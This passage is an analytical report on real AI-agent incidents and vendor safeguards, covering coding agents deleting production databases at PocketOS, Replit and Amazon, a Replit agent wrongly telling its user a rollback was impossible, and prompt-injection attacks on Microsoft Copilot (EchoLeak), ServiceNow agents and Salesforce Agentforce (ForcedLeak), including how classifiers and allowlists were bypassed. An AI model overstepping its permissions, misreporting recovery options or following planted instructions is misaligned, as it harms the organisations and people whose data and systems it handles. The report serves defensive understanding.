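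Some of Railway's assurances go further than its controls. Crane quotes Cooper's first response as "That 1000% shouldn't be possible", followed by a remark that Railway had evals (tests of how an AI system behaves) for this. Abdelwahab mentions evals for Railway's own agent, but that agent had nothing to do with the deletion, and testing an agent doesn't change which commands an API accepts. The title of his post has a similar problem. Guardrails is a Railway feature that lets administrators disable certain actions, but at the time it had only two policies, both about making services reachable from the public internet. The delayed delete, rather than Guardrails, addresses PocketOS's loss.

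Abdelwahab also writes that an agent can't go rogue when it connects through Railway's newer interface for AI tools, because that interface offers only predefined tools. A fixed list restricts an agent, but the agent can still misuse the tools on it. The interface's short-lived tokens are a firmer improvement. They are never stored in a file, so an agent searching the disk would have found none to use, and the customer chooses which projects they can reach.

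### Cursor's claims about destructive actions

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have answered Crane in the days after the deletion. ABC News asked both for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), published after the recovery, notes that neither had made a statement. Cursor's side therefore has to come from its documentation.

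Crane accuses Cursor of marketing safety that it did not deliver. He quotes its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might alter or destroy production systems, and says its best-practice advice stresses human approval for privileged operations. Cursor's *Agent Security*, as it stood in October 2025, used "guardrails" to mean limits on what an agent can do, above all a requirement for a person to approve sensitive actions. By default, a person had to approve any terminal command (a typed instruction to the computer). An agent could generally read files without approval, so it could come across a token that way.

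The deletion was a terminal command. If PocketOS had kept the approval requirement, Cursor should have displayed the full command and waited for someone to accept it. So either PocketOS had allowed commands to run automatically, or the control failed. Crane did not say in his post which setting he used. A thread on Cursor's forum, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, lists three options in versions from that period: ask every time, run commands automatically inside a sandbox (an isolated space with limited access to the rest of the computer), or run everything without asking. Cursor recommended the sandbox and advised against running everything.

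A legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that nobody had configured the agent to require approval before irreversible actions, perhaps because of over-reliance on it. This is the more likely explanation, because many users let agents run automatically and the alternative requires a fault in the product. But such faults do occur. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor agent deleted files after the user had typed an instruction not to run anything. He writes that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from making changes until the user approves.

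Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, as it stood on 10 May 2026, soon after the deletion, called written rules "suggestions, not guarantees" and distinguished them from controls that apply whatever the model produces. It also said that no security boundary exists between an agent and the user's own account. A reader of that page would have known not to depend on a rules file.

Cursor recommends hooks for requirements that must hold. These are small programs, written by the customer or bought from a partner, that run at set points in the agent's work and can block its next action. *Hooks for security and platform teams* (Feldstein, Scherr and McPeak) describes hooks from security companies that check permissions or look for dangerous tool calls. Hooks are optional, and they cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. Cursor's documentation suggests blocking git commands, or the database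 instruction that deletes a table. Neither hook would have caught the PocketOS agent, which sent an ordinary web request to a hosting company. A hook is harder to ignore than a rule in a prompt, but a hook that looks for git commands has the same gap as a rule that mentions only those commands.

Cursor has since loosened its default. According to an August 2026 version of *LLM Safety and Controls*, newer releases start in Auto-review mode. This mode runs pre-approved commands, puts others in a sandbox and judges some of the rest with a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Cursor warns in *Run Modes* that the classifier can wrongly allow or block actions. Its administrator guide, *Security and Privacy Hardening*, lists Auto-review among its "best-effort" protections and human approval among the deterministic ones.

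The default has thus moved some way from an enforced boundary towards an advisory safeguard. The change is sensible in that people who must approve every step grow tired of it and start approving things without reading them. But the August version still described Cursor as requiring approval for any terminal command by default, a few paragraphs before naming Auto-review as the default. A reader who stopped after the first statement would have overestimated the protection.

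### The change that would have prevented the loss

Several changes would have altered the outcome at PocketOS, and the company could have made only some of them itself.

| Change | Who could make it | Likely effect on 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| A token that can manage web addresses but not delete storage | Railway | Railway rejects the command |
| No Railway token in files the agent can read | PocketOS | The agent has nothing to present, unless it finds another token |
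| Approval of every terminal command | PocketOS, in Cursor's settings | The command waits for a person, who has to understand it |
| Confirmation by text message or email | Railway | The deletion waits for an answer from outside the agent's session |
| A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | Railway | Crane undoes the deletion |
| A recent backup with another provider | PocketOS | The deletion succeeds and Crane restores the copy |
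| A rule in the prompt that mentions storage volumes | PocketOS or Cursor | The command becomes less likely |

The best single change is to apply least privilege and limit the token to its job, managing web addresses. That would have prevented both the deletion and the outage without anyone having to read a prompt or notice a problem in time. It would also have protected against a careless employee or a thief.

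The 48-hour delay comes close. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so he could have reversed the deletion without help from Railway's support staff. But a delay helps only with actions that can be postponed. It would have made no difference if the agent had used the same token to change settings or read customers' records.

PocketOS could not create a token limited to web addresses, because Railway did not offer one. But it could have deleted the token after use or stored it out of the agent's reach, and kept a recent backup with a second provider, all on its own. Neither precaution has much to do with AI, as several people who commented on Crane's story said at the time.

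### A code freeze in words

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was using it to build an application and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. The agent deleted data from his production database anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

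It was possible because an agent that was supposed to be working in development could reach the production database. Established software teams usually enforce a freeze with something like a lock that rejects new changes. Lemkin only typed his freeze into a conversation, which did not change the agent's access.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback system, which returns a database to an earlier state. It would also add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code. That mode is the closest to an enforced freeze, provided the software withholds the tools for making changes rather than just telling the model not to use them. The Plan Mode bug that Crane describes at Cursor shows that this takes careful engineering.

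PocketOS had already separated staging from production, but the separation failed because a file contained a token that worked in both. Replit's change will therefore work only if the agent in development has no credentials that production accepts.

After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and later suspected that the agent had made the answer up or lacked information about the recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there. This incident is a better reason than theories about language models to distrust what an agent reports after something goes wrong, including the PocketOS agent's much-quoted reply.

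In March 2026, Chandler reports, Alexey Grigorev was building a website on the same infrastructure as the course platform of his organisation, DataTalks.Club, with no separation between the two. His coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, created duplicates of some components by mistake and deleted the production database while trying to remove them. Grigorev paid for faster support, and Amazon's cloud business restored the data within 24 hours.

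Grigorev then added backups in more places, tested daily that they could be restored, and switched on protection against deletion. None of these measures changed the agent. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had treated the command that destroys infrastructure as something he could delegate.

### Amazon and Kiro

The Amazon case is less certain, because the company disputes much of what the press reported. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business, had let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, work on a problem in a live system. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". The service was down for about 13 hours.

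The incident affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and only in one region of mainland China. The newspaper noted that this was minor compared with a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which disrupted many customers' websites and apps. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and AWS never released its internal report on the cause.

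Amazon blames "user error", in particular misconfigured access controls, and denies that AI was the cause. Amazon argues in its public statement that such incidents can happen with any developer tool, whether or not it uses AI. It told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

This explanation confuses two controls. A request for authorisation lets the engineer decide whether Kiro should go ahead, while permissions determine what the engineer's account may do. Overly broad permissions explain why the system accepted the deletion, but not why the request for authorisation failed to prevent it. Perhaps the engineer approved a step without understanding its effect, or someone had turned the requests off. One senior employee, quoted by The Decoder, said that engineers had let the agent resolve the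 issue "without intervention" and that the results were "entirely foreseeable".

Employees also told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. If so, the engineer's unusually wide access was only part of the problem, because any engineer authorized to delete a production system would pass that right to Kiro, even if every account were configured as intended. The employees said that such changes normally needed a second person's approval but that these engineers had not required it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

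The employees described a second outage, involving another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the Financial Times that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an effect on an internal one, but its public statement calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The anonymous accounts do not provide enough evidence to settle the matter, so only the December outage can support an argument.

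### Permission errors or misleading assurances

Amazon's reading fits the other cases surprisingly well. At PocketOS, Replit and Amazon, an agent used access that it should not have had, and the remedies were ones engineers have long applied to people. Nobody announced a better-worded prompt as the main fix. Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed deletions and Amazon required a second reviewer, and any of these would also protect against a tired employee's mistakes.

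These errors are ordinary, but they can do more damage when an agent is involved. The token at PocketOS had presumably sat in its file without doing harm. A human developer who met a login problem in staging would probably have asked a colleague before trying an unfamiliar credential on a command that deletes storage. The agent tried it within one session. Abdelwahab, writing from Railway's side, similarly argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task and may have no sense of how much depends on the system it is about to delete. Permissions that were tolerable when only people held them may therefore be too broad for an agent, so an operator's own access is a poor starting point for deciding what access the agent should have.

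Amazon was both the vendor and the deployer of Kiro, so a verdict of user error protected its own product. That verdict may still be correct, and the peer review that Amazon introduced is consistent with it, but an outsider cannot check the verdict without the internal report.

Crane had his own interests, since PocketOS had let its customers down and he had contacted lawyers. In his post, he puts nearly all the blame on Railway and Cursor and says little about why a token had been left in a file or why the company had no recent backup outside Railway.

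His charge against Railway is still well supported, mostly by the company's own statements. Railway admits that it steered customers towards tokens with too much access and that its API lacked the 48-hour delay its website had. This was more a failure to warn than a false promise, since customers who had seen the delay on the website had good reason to expect it in the API too.

The case against Cursor is weaker, and much of it depends on whether Crane had turned approvals off, which he has not disclosed. If he had, he gave up the enforced control and kept the advisory one, against the vendor's published advice. If approvals were on, Cursor's product failed to work as documented, and his accusation is fair. David Gerard, a critic of the industry who spoke to Chandler, objects to the word "guardrails" because he thinks companies use it to suggest that they can eliminate these risks. The contradictory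 statements about Cursor's default in August lend his complaint some support, whatever happened at PocketOS.

Neither reading makes Crane's belief unreasonable. He had paid for what he considered the best model available and written explicit rules for it, as he believed vendors recommended. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. That quote comes closer than most of the surveys on agent security to recording the belief that a model will follow its instructions.

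Amazon's reading is more useful to a deployer trying to prevent another deletion, because it points to the account's permissions. It is less fair as a way to assign blame, because a deployer can narrow permissions only as far as the vendor's system allows. However careful PocketOS had been, it could not have obtained a Railway token that only managed web addresses.

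## Microsoft 365 Copilot: filters, labels and inherited permissions

The token at PocketOS had far more permissions than its job required. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams, avoids that problem by using the permissions of the employee who is asking. If only the payroll manager may open a file, Copilot should not be able to show it to Ines. But Copilot also inherits every mistake in her permissions, and an outsider can write text that misleads Copilot into using her access against her company.

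### Files that anyone in the company could open

Copilot answers questions by retrieving content from the customer's mailboxes, stored files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. An enforced permission check limits what it can show each user. According to Microsoft, it shows users only the organisational data they have permission to view.

Files are often visible to many more people than anyone intended. Microsoft explains in its advice to SharePoint customers that people upload files without checking who can open the folder, and that some would rather share with a large group than name individuals. Copilot then draws on everything the user has access to.

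Suppose a personnel manager preparing a pay review saved a spreadsheet of salaries on a SharePoint site that the whole company could open, and nobody noticed. Ines could have opened the file, but she had no reason to visit the site or search for it. Three years later the company switches on Copilot, and she asks what pay rise someone in her role could expect. Copilot finds the spreadsheet and bases its answer on her colleagues' salaries, including Marek's. She did not ask about Marek, so her question gave the model little reason to refuse. The permission check correctly let the file through because Ines had access to it.

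Microsoft's *Copilot Security Assessment*, a sales leaflet, uses much the same example. It claims that widely shared salary data stays safe only because employees "don't go poking around". The leaflet advertises a service for finding such files, which gives its publisher a reason to present the problem as universal. A November 2024 Business Insider report, which Slashdot quotes, is better evidence. It reported that some IT departments had chosen "allow all" for their company's HR software to avoid having to select users. After deploying Copilot, some customers found that employees could read an executive's inbox or sensitive HR documents. The report relies partly on an unnamed Microsoft employee familiar with the complaints and doesn't show how many customers had the problem.

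Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* correctly attributes oversharing to permissions, but Copilot changed the consequences of those permissions by making files easier to find. The difficulty of finding a file had been an informal safeguard, and a company could rely on it for years without realising.

Administrators can look for such files before switching Copilot on. Microsoft's SharePoint Advanced Management tools flag sites without owners and content open to everyone in the company. According to Petri, the tools are now included with even a single Copilot licence. Microsoft also offers reports that find public links and count how many people can open a site, without double-counting those who belong to more than one group. NHS England encourages organisations adopting Copilot to work out which data sets Copilot may use, starting from their existing register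 of information.

Correcting thousands of permissions takes time, so Microsoft advises customers to find the riskiest sites and limit Copilot's use of them in the meantime. One setting, Restricted Content Discovery, hides a site from Copilot. It would have kept the salary spreadsheet out of Copilot's answer to Ines, but she could still have opened the file herself. Encryption can also limit who opens a file. Microsoft says that, with some exceptions, Copilot can't read a closed file in SharePoint or OneDrive if its label encrypts it and whoever applied the label chose who may open it.

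### EchoLeak

Inherited permissions rest on the assumption that the employee asking the question is also the one giving the instructions. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could give Copilot instructions by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of an indirect prompt injection against Copilot. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved that email, the instructions could lead Copilot to pick out sensitive information and send it to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft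 Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. In Ravia's more technical account, Copilot retrieves the email through a search, so the attack also depended on someone asking a suitable question.

Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the conversation so far and any files or messages it had retrieved. Only employees could use Copilot, and it retrieved material with the employee's own permissions, so the permission check did not block the retrieval. The flaw made oversharing more dangerous, because an outsider could obtain the salary spreadsheet through an employee who could open it.

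Microsoft's main barrier was a classifier meant to catch such emails before they reached the model, but it let the researchers' email through. Ravia explains that the email's instructions could easily pass for instructions to the person receiving it, and that developers have few good examples of real attacks to train a classifier on. Office workers often get emails telling them to look something up and send it on, and a classifier that blocked all such emails would make Copilot useless for email.

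The classifier was not the only safeguard that failed. Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, and another rule limited where the user's browser could fetch images. These fixed rules did not depend on the model's judgement, but both had exceptions that the researchers used. If the rules had been complete, a manipulated model could not have sent the data out by this route. In *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, Reddy and Gujral also describe the attack as a chain of bypasses that included the classifier and the removal of links.

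*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem before it affected any customers and that customers did not need to do anything. The repair took about five months. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, then found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June.

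Aim knew of no affected customers either, but Ravia cites Microsoft's confirmation of this, so the public evidence comes mainly from Microsoft. Microsoft runs the service and is in the best position to know, though its customers could not repeat the check.

As far as Aim knows, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Even a customer who understood that the classifier was advisory could only have reduced the damage, by limiting what each employee could open or by not using Copilot. Aim sells protection against attacks of this kind, so Gruss has a commercial interest in calling the prospect of deploying agents terrifying. But he also told Goldman that a lasting fix would need a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, which customers would not get by buying another filter.

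### Labelled emails that Copilot summarised anyway

Some companies want to keep material away from an AI model even when the person using the model is allowed to read it. A law firm, for example, might have promised a client that no AI would process the client's documents. Microsoft offers a control for this. Someone marks an email with a sensitivity label such as "Confidential", and an administrator writes a data-loss-prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. The software only has to recognise the label, so the decision doesn't depend on the email's wording or on the model.

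Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* calls data loss prevention (DLP) policies "the enforcement mechanism" for keeping content out of AI interactions. Microsoft says in its documentation that an excluded item may still appear in an answer's citations, but that its content "isn't used in the response or accessed by Copilot". Microsoft's listed exceptions include calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 and files that a user uploads into a prompt, but not emails in the Sent Items or Drafts folders.

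In early 2026 Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails from those two folders. Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes notice CW1226324, in which Microsoft acknowledged to administrators that Copilot was processing labelled emails incorrectly. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a "code issue" caused the problem and did not appear to affect other folders.

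Microsoft issued the notice on 3 February, and The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* covers the alerts from then on. Within three hours of logging the problem, Microsoft had identified the faulty code and begun to deploy a patch. A week later it dated the problem to 21 January. Office365ITPros takes this to be the day customers first reported it, but The Stack says it is unclear whether the date refers to the first reports or to an update that broke the control. If it refers to the first reports, the fault may be older. On 19 February the fix had still not reached all customers.

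The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which could have meant that the summaries were bad. Administrators who had set up a DLP policy needed to know that it was not working. The Stack suggests that the fault went largely unnoticed because the description sounded harmless, until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later.

After The Stack's article appeared, Microsoft said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably correct, because the emails were ones the user had written. One user could not have used the fault to read another's drafts. Microsoft added that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but conceded that Copilot had not excluded protected content as designed.

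The policy was still switched on but had no effect on two folders, so "intact" is a generous description. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* points out that customers had configured their policies correctly, and that the user's clearance was never in question. Copilot processed emails that the customers had decided it should not process. A summary can also spread further than the original email, for instance if the user pastes it into an unlabelled document.

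Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether any information had left a customer's organisation or crossed boundaries within it, and there is no public evidence that any did. The known harm is therefore small compared with what EchoLeak could have caused, although in this case Microsoft much more clearly failed to do what it had documented.

### A mistaken belief and a broken promise

Some customers expected Microsoft's classifier to catch every hostile email, which a classifier cannot do. It was reasonable to expect the DLP policy to keep labelled emails out of Copilot, because Microsoft had documented that behaviour, but its enforcement was faulty.

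The first customer should learn that the filter is advisory and look for limits outside the model, although in 2025 Microsoft offered none that would have stopped EchoLeak. The second customer had already chosen a limit outside the model, so more training on the difference between advisory and enforced safeguards would not have helped. That customer needed Microsoft to test the control better and to warn plainly when it failed.

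Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance architect, told The Stack that most executives believe applying a label fulfils their duty of care. He thinks the fault proves that a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push". Tony Redmond, who runs Office365ITPros, called the fault embarrassing and questioned how Microsoft tests its software, but he told The Stack that labels and DLP policies were still sound and that a bug had stopped them working. He still recommends the policy to every organisation that uses Copilot.

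Microsoft has the stronger argument. An enforced boundary can still fail, because software has bugs. But the label fault had one cause, which Microsoft found within hours, and a single labelled email in the right folder was enough to reveal it. A classifier is harder to test, because an attacker can word the next email differently.

The salary spreadsheet is an example of a mistaken belief. Microsoft never promised to hide a file from people who were allowed to open it, and it warned customers about oversharing. The company in the example could have corrected the permissions at any time.

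### What administrators could check

Redmond's article describes a test that any administrator can run. He sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. A thorough administrator would repeat this with a sent message, a draft and a received message, and rerun the tests from time to time, because Microsoft can change the service without any action by the customer. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a test run sooner may give a misleading result.

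Few people seem to have done this. Microsoft's notice listed Redmond's organisation as affected, but he learned of the fault only from a reader's comment. By the time he tested, the fix had arrived. If a specialist who writes about this control can miss the failure, most customers will too. Redmond argues that Microsoft should have caught it, since Sent Items is an obvious place to find confidential email.

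Alerts would probably not have helped, because they are raised when a policy matches an item, and software that skips the check is unlikely to raise one. When Microsoft (2025) announced the control for emails, the preview did not produce alerts or audit records. Office365ITPros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) had found the same gap in the preview for documents, which made it very hard to know when the policy had blocked something. Microsoft has since added alerts and a mode for simulating a policy.

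| What a customer might want to know | Who could find out |
|---|---|
| Which sites and files the whole company can open | Administrators, from SharePoint's permission reports |
| Whether Copilot excludes a labelled email | Administrators, with a test email in each folder |
| How often the classifier misses a hostile email | Microsoft |
| Whether anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer | Microsoft |
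| When the label fault began, and what introduced it | Microsoft |

Even the customer's own records were not always reliable. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw that let Copilot access files without leaving a complete entry in the audit log, which companies use to see who opened what. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes that Microsoft did not notify customers, so they did not know that their logs might have gaps. The researcher who reported the flaw recalls, in an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, being told that it would not get a CVE number because customers had nothing to install. But EchoLeak had received one two months earlier, although it required no action from customers either. An administrator investigating a leak from before the fix could clear an employee because the relevant entry was missing from the log.

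Redmond wanted Microsoft to publish a report explaining whether the label fault had always existed or began with a later change. Without that information, a customer can't tell how long its confidential emails were exposed to Copilot.

### Changes by late 2026

Microsoft has fixed both faults, but researchers keep finding ways to make Copilot disclose data. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a June notice, describes a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed and rated critical, with a score of 6.5. It records no exploitation. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) says that the security company Varonis discovered the flaw, which let an attacker steal emails and authentication codes using a specially made link. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*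 (2026) reports that Varonis found another flaw involving such a link, and that Microsoft patched it in August. Both attacks used prompt injection, so fixing EchoLeak had blocked one attack but not removed the underlying weakness.

The most relevant new control lets administrators keep emails from outside the company out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft (2026) said in a July version of its announcement that the control is meant to reduce the influence of untrusted content on what Copilot writes. It filters emails by sender, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording the message. It would have blocked EchoLeak as the researchers demonstrated it, if Microsoft's software applied the rule correctly.

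With this control on, a sales department that uses Copilot to summarise customers' emails would lose much of the benefit, and hostile text could still arrive in a shared document or from a colleague's hijacked account. The control is off by default. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) scheduled a public preview for June 2026, and in November Microsoft postponed general release from early 2027 to June 2027.

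Microsoft has also extended the label control, which had covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive. A copy of a 2026 notice, itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, describes the extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, including on an employee's own computer. Microsoft has announced a standard message that tells users when a policy keeps Copilot from using some content. This should make it easier to tell an enforced block from a model's refusal, which can look much the same to the user.

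Existing permissions still determine what Copilot can show each user, including overshared files. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* summarises the guidance on this, which Microsoft updated on 18 August 2026.

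## ServiceNow and Salesforce: protection switched on, defaults left open

Companies use ServiceNow's platform for IT tickets, staff requests and customer cases. Like Copilot, the agents in Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, normally work with the permissions of whoever starts them. Salesforce's Agentforce does similar work on sales and customer records. In 2025 security researchers planted text in records on both platforms and got the agents to disclose data to someone with no right to it. ServiceNow replied that its software was behaving as intended, and revised its documentation. Salesforce changed what its platform allows.

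### How one ticket exposed another

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published tests by Aaron Costello, then its head of research. Costello restricted two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One reads and categorizes incident tickets. The other can read, create and update tickets and similar records.

Costello also created an ordinary user account, which could file tickets but not read other people's. From that account, he filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent reading it to copy in the contents of a second ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, the agents followed these instructions, and the ordinary user could read the copied contents. If the ordinary user had been Ines and the second ticket had been Marek's complaint about his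 salary, she would have learned what he earns.

Every permission check worked, because the agents had the administrator's permissions, which allowed them to read and update both tickets. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email record contents to an outsider.

Three default settings let the agents work together. Both language models that customers could choose for conversations supported agent discovery, which lets one agent find another. Agents published to the same chat assistant automatically joined one team. Each published agent was "discoverable" unless someone changed the setting. When an agent could not finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searched the team for one that could. Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, don't realise this component exists.

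The setting's name, "discoverable," doesn't specify who or what can find the agent. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer* defines it as allowing an agent to run when the agent matches what a user has said. An administrator relying on that definition would expect people, but not other agents, to find the agent.

### What "enabled" meant

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout Costello's tests. It is an advisory safeguard and part of Now Assist Guardian, a set of filters around the model. ServiceNow's model card for Guardian lists a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, as one of two models that identify injection attempts.

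Costello does not say whether he had set the protection to block attempts or only to log them. Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, says in a Q&A about Guardian that the default is logging, which records a suspected injection but lets the response through. If Costello kept the default, we can learn little from his result about how well the classifier works, because even a correct detection would not have blocked anything. But an administrator who saw that prompt injection protection was on would naturally have expected it to do more than log attempts.

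The default seems to have changed since then. In July 2025, ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* presented blocking as an optional addition to logging. By 12 March 2026, ServiceNow's revised instructions gave "block and log" as the default. Two weeks later, however, ServiceNow's *Configure security controls* advised customers to start with logging before enabling blocking, which makes little sense if blocking is already on. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* also describes blocking as something the customer can add. An administrator would do better to check the setting than to rely on these descriptions.

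The March 2026 default does not cover custom skills, which are AI functions that customers build themselves, or skills that ServiceNow classes as "Platform". ServiceNow lists its AI agents skill under "Platform", so the default may not cover the agents either, and its setup instructions have a separate step for enabling Guardian for them. Guardian's check on tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside software, is also off by default, according to ServiceNow's reference list of settings.

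ServiceNow does state clearly in *Configure security controls* that Guardian does not control access, calling it "a runtime layer, not an access layer".

### Settings that limit the agents

Costello recommends several changes that customers can make for themselves, and ServiceNow has added others.

| Setting | Default | Effect of the stricter choice |
|---|---|---|
| Execution mode of each tool | The customer chooses when adding the tool | A person reviews each action before it happens |
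| Override that makes all tools run unsupervised | Off | Leaving it off preserves any supervision the customer has chosen |
| Agent teams | Agents on the same assistant share a team | An agent can call only those that work on the same task |
| Discoverable | On for each published agent | Other agents cannot find this one |
| Agent discovery in the chat assistant | The software decides for each request | The assistant answers questions without using agents |
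| Role filtering | The customer must configure it | The agent inherits only some of the user's roles |
| Guardian's response to a suspected injection | Logging in 2025, apparently blocking by March 2026 | Guardian withholds the response if it detects the injection |

Putting the agents in separate teams would have been the most dependable defence in Costello's test, because the agent that sorted tickets could not have called the one that updated them. Nobody would have had to notice anything suspicious. Costello concedes that a misled agent could still misuse whatever its own team can do. Under supervision, the administrator would have seen the copying before it happened, but would have had to realise that it was unrelated to sorting a ticket.

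Chen, another ServiceNow employee, explains that role filtering arrived in December 2025. It limits an agent to a chosen subset of the roles held by the person who starts it. It could have kept an agent from making someone an administrator, but it would have helped less against the copying, since agents that handle tickets need access to them.

### "Intended behaviour"

Costello writes that ServiceNow's security team confirmed the behaviour was intended and updated the documentation to make it clearer. He doesn't dispute this. He told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings.

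ServiceNow intended agents to find one another and to act with the permissions of whoever started them. The complaint was that these features combined to let an ordinary user read a stranger's ticket, which ServiceNow presumably did not intend. Its reply that the behaviour was intended is still useful to customers, because it means they will have to change the settings themselves. Many vendors don't count behaviour like this as a vulnerability and so issue no patch or security alert, which means an administrator who doesn't reread the documentation may never hear of it.

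Letting only administrators start the agents made a successful injection more dangerous, because the agents then always ran with an administrator's permissions. An administrator who saw this restriction, and saw that the injection protection was on, could easily conclude that the setup was cautious. An agent's access control list determines who may start the agent, while what the agent can do depends on the identity it runs under and on role filtering. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, calls it "a common source of confusion" to assume that the list determines what the agent may do.

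ServiceNow has made some defaults stricter. When it introduced access lists for agents, any agent without its own list was open by default. ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration* (2026) acknowledges that this expanded "the platform attack surface". New installations now deny access to any agent that has no list. Customers who upgrade keep the open default unless they opt in to the new one, though they see a warning about agents without lists.

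Since January 2026, ServiceNow has turned on some agents and AI skills automatically, as its *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* explains. When a customer upgrades, this includes features that nobody there had ever turned on, provided the relevant product is installed and no administrator has adjusted the feature's roles. Features that an administrator had turned off stay off. A customer who upgrades without changing any settings can therefore end up with more active agents and still have the older, more permissive access rule.

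### ForcedLeak

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves what a visitor types into a form on a company's website to the customer database as a lead, the record of a possible sale. Anyone can fill in the form. Noma Security's *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes how the company's researchers submitted a lead containing instructions for Agentforce. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent to read the lead and reply to its questions. The agent then treated them as part of the employee's request and collected the email addresses of other leads.

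To extract the data, the researchers had the agent write an answer that made the employee's browser send the addresses to an outside server. Salesforce guarded against this by allowing the browser to load images only from a list of trusted domains, whatever the agent wrote. But the registration of one domain on the list had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for $5. Because the domain was still on the list, the browser sent them the data.

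The browser enforced the list correctly, just as Railway's software correctly accepted PocketOS's token, but the list wrongly allowed a lapsed domain. Customers had little chance of catching the mistake, since Salesforce maintained the list and a lapsed domain on it looks the same as any other.

Noma also criticised Agentforce for answering questions unrelated to sales, such as what colour you get by mixing red and yellow. Restricting the agent to sales questions might have made it harder to manipulate, but a request for leads' email addresses is ordinary sales work, so a topic filter probably would not have blocked it.

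Noma reported the flaw, which it rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back control of the lapsed domain and, from 8 September, enforced a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce and its other generative AI services. *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, an analysis by the security company PromptArmor, explains that Agentforce's chat replaces every web address not on the list with a placeholder before an answer appears. An agent that has followed planted instructions can still write an address containing stolen data, but the browser never receives that address and so can't request it.

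This change was mandatory. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting their services.

### A second way out of Agentforce

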